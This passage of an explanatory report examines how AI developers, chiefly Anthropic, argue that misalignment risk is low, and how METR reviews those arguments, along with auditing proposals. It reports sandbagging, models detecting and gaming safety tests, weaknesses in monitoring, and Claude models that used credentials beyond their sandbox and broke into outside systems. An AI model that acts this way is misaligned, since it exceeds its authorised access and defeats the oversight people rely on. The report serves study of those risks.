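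Most of the experts thought the framework was comprehensive and that experienced assessors could learn it easily. They were less sure that companies would use it, and one expert could not imagine any organisation they had worked with agreeing to outside assurance. Some interviewees without a technical background struggled with the questions. One doubted that people seeking housing would understand them at all.

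Kim and colleagues call this evidence exploratory. They did not collect data, performance results or documents from either system, so they tested the interviews much more thoroughly than the ratings of what an organisation produces. They also interviewed no one the housing tool would affect. They used the interviews about the labelling tool to help design the rating scale, then applied the scale to the same tool, so the scale's success there is weaker evidence than its success at the housing agency.

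The researchers want to follow systems over several years and compare teams that use the framework with teams that don't. A quicker check, which would also suit Canada's questionnaire, is to have several teams rate the same system. Because the lowest rating determines the overall grade, a disagreement about one of the 41 subjects could change the result.

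## What does assurance of the most capable AI models rest on?

Developers of a general-purpose AI model can't list every task people will give it. They also have no past rate to measure for the harms they most want to rule out, because those harms have never happened. The *Risk Report* (August 2026) from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, nevertheless tries to show that such harms are unlikely. Part of it covers misalignment, in which a model acts on aims its developers did not intend.

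Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low for the models it had in mid-July 2026, mainly Claude Mythos 5 and an unreleased "Model 2". Its previous rating was "very low". Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) attributes the increase to recent cybersecurity incidents.

### The argument behind "low"

Anthropic divides the conclusion into eight claims, much as an assurance case does. The table paraphrases the six that carry most of the argument.

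| Question | Anthropic's answer |
|---|---|
| Can the models do harm covertly? | Strong covert capabilities are unlikely |
| How much harm would come from misalignment already found? | Expected harm is low |
| Is there severe misalignment that nobody has found and that affects the model everywhere? | Very unlikely |
| How much harm would come from severe misalignment that nobody has found and that appears only in some situations? | Expected harm is low |
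| Would safeguards prevent a catastrophe from known or situation-specific misalignment? | Likely |
| Would safeguards prevent a catastrophe from hidden misalignment that affects the model everywhere? | Somewhat likely |

Anthropic is least confident in the last answer. For the worst kind of misalignment, it therefore relies mostly on the models not being misaligned in that way, or not being able to act on it effectively.

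Some of the evidence is quantitative, such as tests of what the models can do and how they behave, and evaluations of the software that monitors their use inside Anthropic. The rest depends more on judgement. For instance, Anthropic argues that hidden misalignment is unlikely, based on its experience with earlier models and the details of how it trained these ones. It must also judge whether it has thought of every way a catastrophe could happen. It states most of its answers in words rather than as probabilities.

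Several lines of evidence could also fail for the same reason. Anthropic acknowledges that its models may recognise tests more often than it believes. If they do, this weakens its assessment of the current models, as well as the evidence from the good record of any earlier models that also recognised their tests.

Anthropic included Claude's own review of the assessment. Claude might find mistakes in the reasoning, but its approval is weak evidence that it is aligned, since a misaligned model could approve too.

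### Why METR agreed with the conclusion but not the evidence

In October, METR, a non-profit that measures the capabilities of AI models, published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They put less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training.

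They also called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

A reviewer can reject the evidence for a conclusion but accept the conclusion on other grounds. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's earlier argument that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. It found that Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey and had counted a missing answer as a "no". On that evidence alone, METR would probably have disagreed. It agreed because of its own tests and because nobody had publicly reported the model automating a key field. In its review of a separate report on the risk of sabotage by the same model,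 METR (2026) relied partly on weeks of public use without a major incident.

This kind of evidence arrives only after release, so it does not exist for a model like Model 2, which Anthropic uses internally and does not plan to release. Anthropic considers catastrophic harm less likely from outside use than from use inside the company, which is the setting outsiders can see least.

The October review had other limits. Jurkovic and colleagues describe it as relatively lightweight and based solely on the internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed any part, but it removed nothing, and METR says it changed none of its own conclusions during Anthropic's checks.

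### The argument from limited capability

If a model cannot carry out a harmful plan, it matters less whether it would try to. This argument is attractive because testers can measure ability more directly than intention. They can give a model a task and see whether it succeeds.

The argument is stronger for some harms than others. In an earlier pilot report on Claude Opus 4, Anthropic (2025) said evidence about the model gave strong reassurance about harms that require long, reliable work without detection, but less about harms that a single action could cause. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) also relied partly on that model's limited capabilities.

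A simple calculation explains the difference. Suppose a covert plan has 20 steps, and the model must complete each one without anyone noticing.

| Chance of success at each step | Chance of completing all 20 steps |
|---|---|
| 80% | 1% |
| 95% | 36% |
| 99% | 82% |

A model that succeeds at each step 80% of the time would almost always fail at the whole plan, but it would be quite likely to succeed at a harm that took one step. The protection that comes from needing many steps can also disappear quickly. In the table, raising the success rate at each step from 80% to 95% makes the whole plan about 30 times as likely to succeed.

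Two assumptions need checking: that testers have seen the model's best effort, and that somebody notices failed attempts. The first may be false if the model deliberately does badly in a test, which researchers call sandbagging, or if testers give it poor tools or too little time. The second matters because a plan with a 1% chance of success is much more worrying if the model can try it 100 times without anyone reacting.

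### Why the argument weakens as models improve

METR expresses capability as a time horizon, which is the length of task, in a skilled person's working time, that a model has a 50% chance of completing. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported that time horizons on METR's largely software-based tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. Time horizons were about an hour in March 2025. The best public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers.

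At that pace, time horizons grow about tenfold in a year. Anthropic's conclusion applied to the models it had on 15 July, and METR published its review on 20 October. If the trend held, time horizons grew by about 85% between those dates, so an argument that was sound in July could be out of date before an outside reviewer had finished checking it.

A model with a 27-hour time horizon fails half the time on tasks of that length, and METR's tasks do not require it to hide what it is doing, so the figure does not show that the model can reliably do 27 hours of covert work. But as the horizon grows, the model also becomes more reliable on shorter tasks. If a model is equally likely to fail at any moment, one with a one-hour horizon has a 95% chance of completing a task of about four and a half minutes, and one with a 27-hour horizon has the same chance on a task of about two hours.

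Models are still weaker at work that requires judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the evaluations useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. This weakness still gives some support to the argument from limited capability, since a long deception would probably require judgement too. But nobody has shown that designing a good evaluation and deceiving a colleague require the same ability, and Kinniment and colleagues found that models are also improving at hard-to-score tasks.

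Measurement also becomes less precise as models approach the limits of a test. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, discusses its estimate that Claude Opus 4.6 can do about 12 hours of work. The 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours because the model had nearly exhausted the available tasks. The upper end matters for a safety argument, because a developer cannot use an estimate of 12 hours to show that a model cannot do 40 hours of work if 66 is also plausible.

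Anthropic has the same difficulty. According to a news report carried by Webull, the company said its most concrete task-based evaluations had begun to "saturate", and that it was less confident than before in its assessment of the risk from automated research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

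### When a model suspects that it is being tested

As models become more capable of harm, developers have to rely more on evidence that the models would not choose to cause it. Most of this evidence comes from giving a model an opportunity to misbehave and recording what it does. The result is hard to interpret if the model can tell that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. OpenAI has found that its newer models can often tell, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026).

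Suppose an assessor thinks there is a 5% chance that a model is severely misaligned, and that an aligned model always passes the tests. If the tests would expose nine in ten misaligned models, a passing score lowers that estimate to about 0.5%. If misaligned models usually recognise the tests and behave well, so that the tests would expose only one in ten, the same passing score lowers it only to about 4.5%.

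In November 2026 Anthropic rated the risk of unsafe high-stakes behaviour from Claude Mythos 5.2 as low, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). In a deliberately weakened test environment, the model used files or credentials from outside the environment in a few per cent of scenarios, compared with well over a third for Mythos 5. But Mythos 5.2 was more likely than other recent Claude models to voice suspicion that it was being tested, which Anthropic said made its real-world behaviour harder to predict.

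The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tested a pre-release version of the model. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that in nearly every case, the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

The improvement over Mythos 5 could mean that the new model is safer, better at spotting tests, or both. Another recent model, Claude Opus 5.5, had about the same low rate of misconduct but said less often that it suspected a test, which favours a real improvement. However, the two models may differ in other ways, and a model can suspect a test without saying so.

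Testers who counted only the runs in which a model gave no sign of suspecting a test would have few left. If the model mentioned a possible test in 950 of 1,000 runs, 50 would remain. Even if none of those showed misconduct, the rule of three would put the upper limit on the misconduct rate at 6%, far too high to rule out a rare disaster.

Evaluation awareness was already an important problem in reviews of earlier models. In March 2026, METR's main disagreement with the sabotage report on Opus 4.6 was that this awareness might have affected Anthropic's alignment assessment (METR, 2026).

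A model can also mistake a real situation for a test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. Testers had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had given them access. Anthropic found that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly, though it found no attempt at concealment. More realistic tests may make models less likely to behave well only because they suspect a test, but models also need to act safely when they wrongly believe that nothing is at stake.

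### Can monitoring make up the difference?

A developer that can't establish what a model would do can still try to catch dangerous behavior as it happens. A common method is to have another AI model review the model's actions and written reasoning, and to block anything dangerous. Unlike testing, this covers real use, so the developer doesn't have to build a convincing imitation of it.

But Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties monitoring depends on are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected. Their evidence comes from AISI's pre-release tests of leading models.

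Anthropic's search for break-ins shows that even searching past records is difficult. It first scanned about 141,000 transcripts in which it thought Claude could have had internet access, and found three incidents. That search had missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that this scan flagged. It found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity. The second search was much more thorough, but it still depended on Claude recognising misconduct by Claude models.

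### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and NVIDIA signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Trump has adopted "super intelligence" as a term for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of checks. The accord is voluntary and creates no new regulatory requirements, although Trump called it morally binding.

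In December the companies agreed on deadlines, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists.

| Layer | What it should do | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, and prevent unintended hacking | Publish a plan by 31 December 2026, set minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 |
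| Internal team | Check that the controls work and that staff fix problems | Form it by 31 December 2026 |
| Outside auditor or evaluator | Assess independently whether the controls work | Hire one by 31 December 2026 |
| Independent board committee | Receive reports from the other three layers and make sure that staff fix problems | Aim to meet by 31 January 2027 |

The layers address a weakness in Anthropic's arrangement with METR, because an auditor's findings would go to directors who are supposed to make sure someone acts on them. They also cover training and internal use, so checks need not wait for a release. For similar reasons, METR (2026) has argued for periodic assessments of a whole company, and it tried the approach with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026).

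Each company has to hire its auditor a month before its minimum standards are due. The company writes those standards itself, so an auditor could confirm that it meets a weak standard. The auditors also have no deadline for finishing, so an audit may describe models that the company has already replaced.

### The developers' case

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues that a safety-minded company has to remain among the leaders. In a reply to critics, reproduced in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he calls this a "race to the top", in which Anthropic raises expectations for its competitors by showing that a company can build AI responsibly. He cites costly decisions such as Anthropic's support for California's AI safety law, SB 53, and its strong safeguards against biological weapons.

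Amodei has also proposed that every leading developer give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. The evaluators would check safety commitments, report incidents and examine how the company trains its models. He compares them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. Anthropic has committed to providing this access without waiting for other companies.

An evaluator inside the company could see how a model behaves in ordinary work and ask for the raw data behind a summary, which would address the narrow access METR had for its October review. METR had much wider access for its later work on automated research, but the public gained less from it. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could still publish its main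 conclusions and state that the redactions affected them. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises the central estimate, that capabilities were advancing at about twice their earlier rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to three times.

Anthropic said it made the redactions to protect information that could help other developers move faster. This is a reasonable safety concern as well as a commercial one, but readers cannot tell which redactions serve which purpose.

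### Who is qualified, and who is independent?

The accord is one of many US proposals for outside assessment. CDT's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) describes others, including private organisations that certify models, a single body that tests them, and a government agency that approves them before release. CDT warns that a badly designed scheme could overlook the most important causes of risk, neglect the harms that most affect people, or protect AI companies more than the public. It cites the example of New York City's audits of hiring tools, which it considers too narrow to have changed employers' behaviour much.

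CDT's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) says that outside assessors could reduce conflicts of interest and bring a wider range of expertise. But it cautions that it is still notoriously difficult to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors intend, and that there is little agreement about the main risks.

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the accord does not define who may carry out an assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore meet the same commitment with audits of very different quality. Desai recommends minimum qualifications, disclosure of commercial relationships, outside review of the assessors' work and, where appropriate, accreditation. Her firm, Schellman, sells accredited assurance and would probably gain from such rules, but the accord does leave these points undefined.

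Professional auditors know how to test whether a company's controls work, but they may not recognise a model that is sandbagging. Technical evaluators such as METR have the opposite strengths. Desai accepts that neither background qualifies someone to assess everything, which suggests that a company needs both kinds of assessor.

Expertise and independence can also conflict, because many of the people who understand these models best have worked with their developers. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is too close to Anthropic, has too few staff, and has only authority that Anthropic could withdraw. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works in a shared research centre that hosts some of them. These ties do not show that METR softened its conclusions, and its published criticism of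 Anthropic's evidence is a reason to doubt that it did. Gyges's point about authority is harder to answer, because a developer can end an agreement with an evaluator it hired, whereas a bank cannot dismiss its regulator's supervisors.

Better rules on independence would not settle what an auditor should check. Cotra (2026) writes in a personal essay, *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, that developers do not make standardised safety claims that an outsider could clearly confirm or refute, and that researchers have no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control. She thinks talk of "auditing" is premature, and that standards cannot develop while everyone relies on judgements whose basis is hidden.

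Her case for openness conflicts with Anthropic's reason for redacting evidence. A government body with access to the full evidence could keep it from competitors and would be harder for a developer to dismiss. Other researchers still could not examine the evidence and improve the methods, so developers would need to publish at least the test designs, the failure rates and the reasons for each rating.
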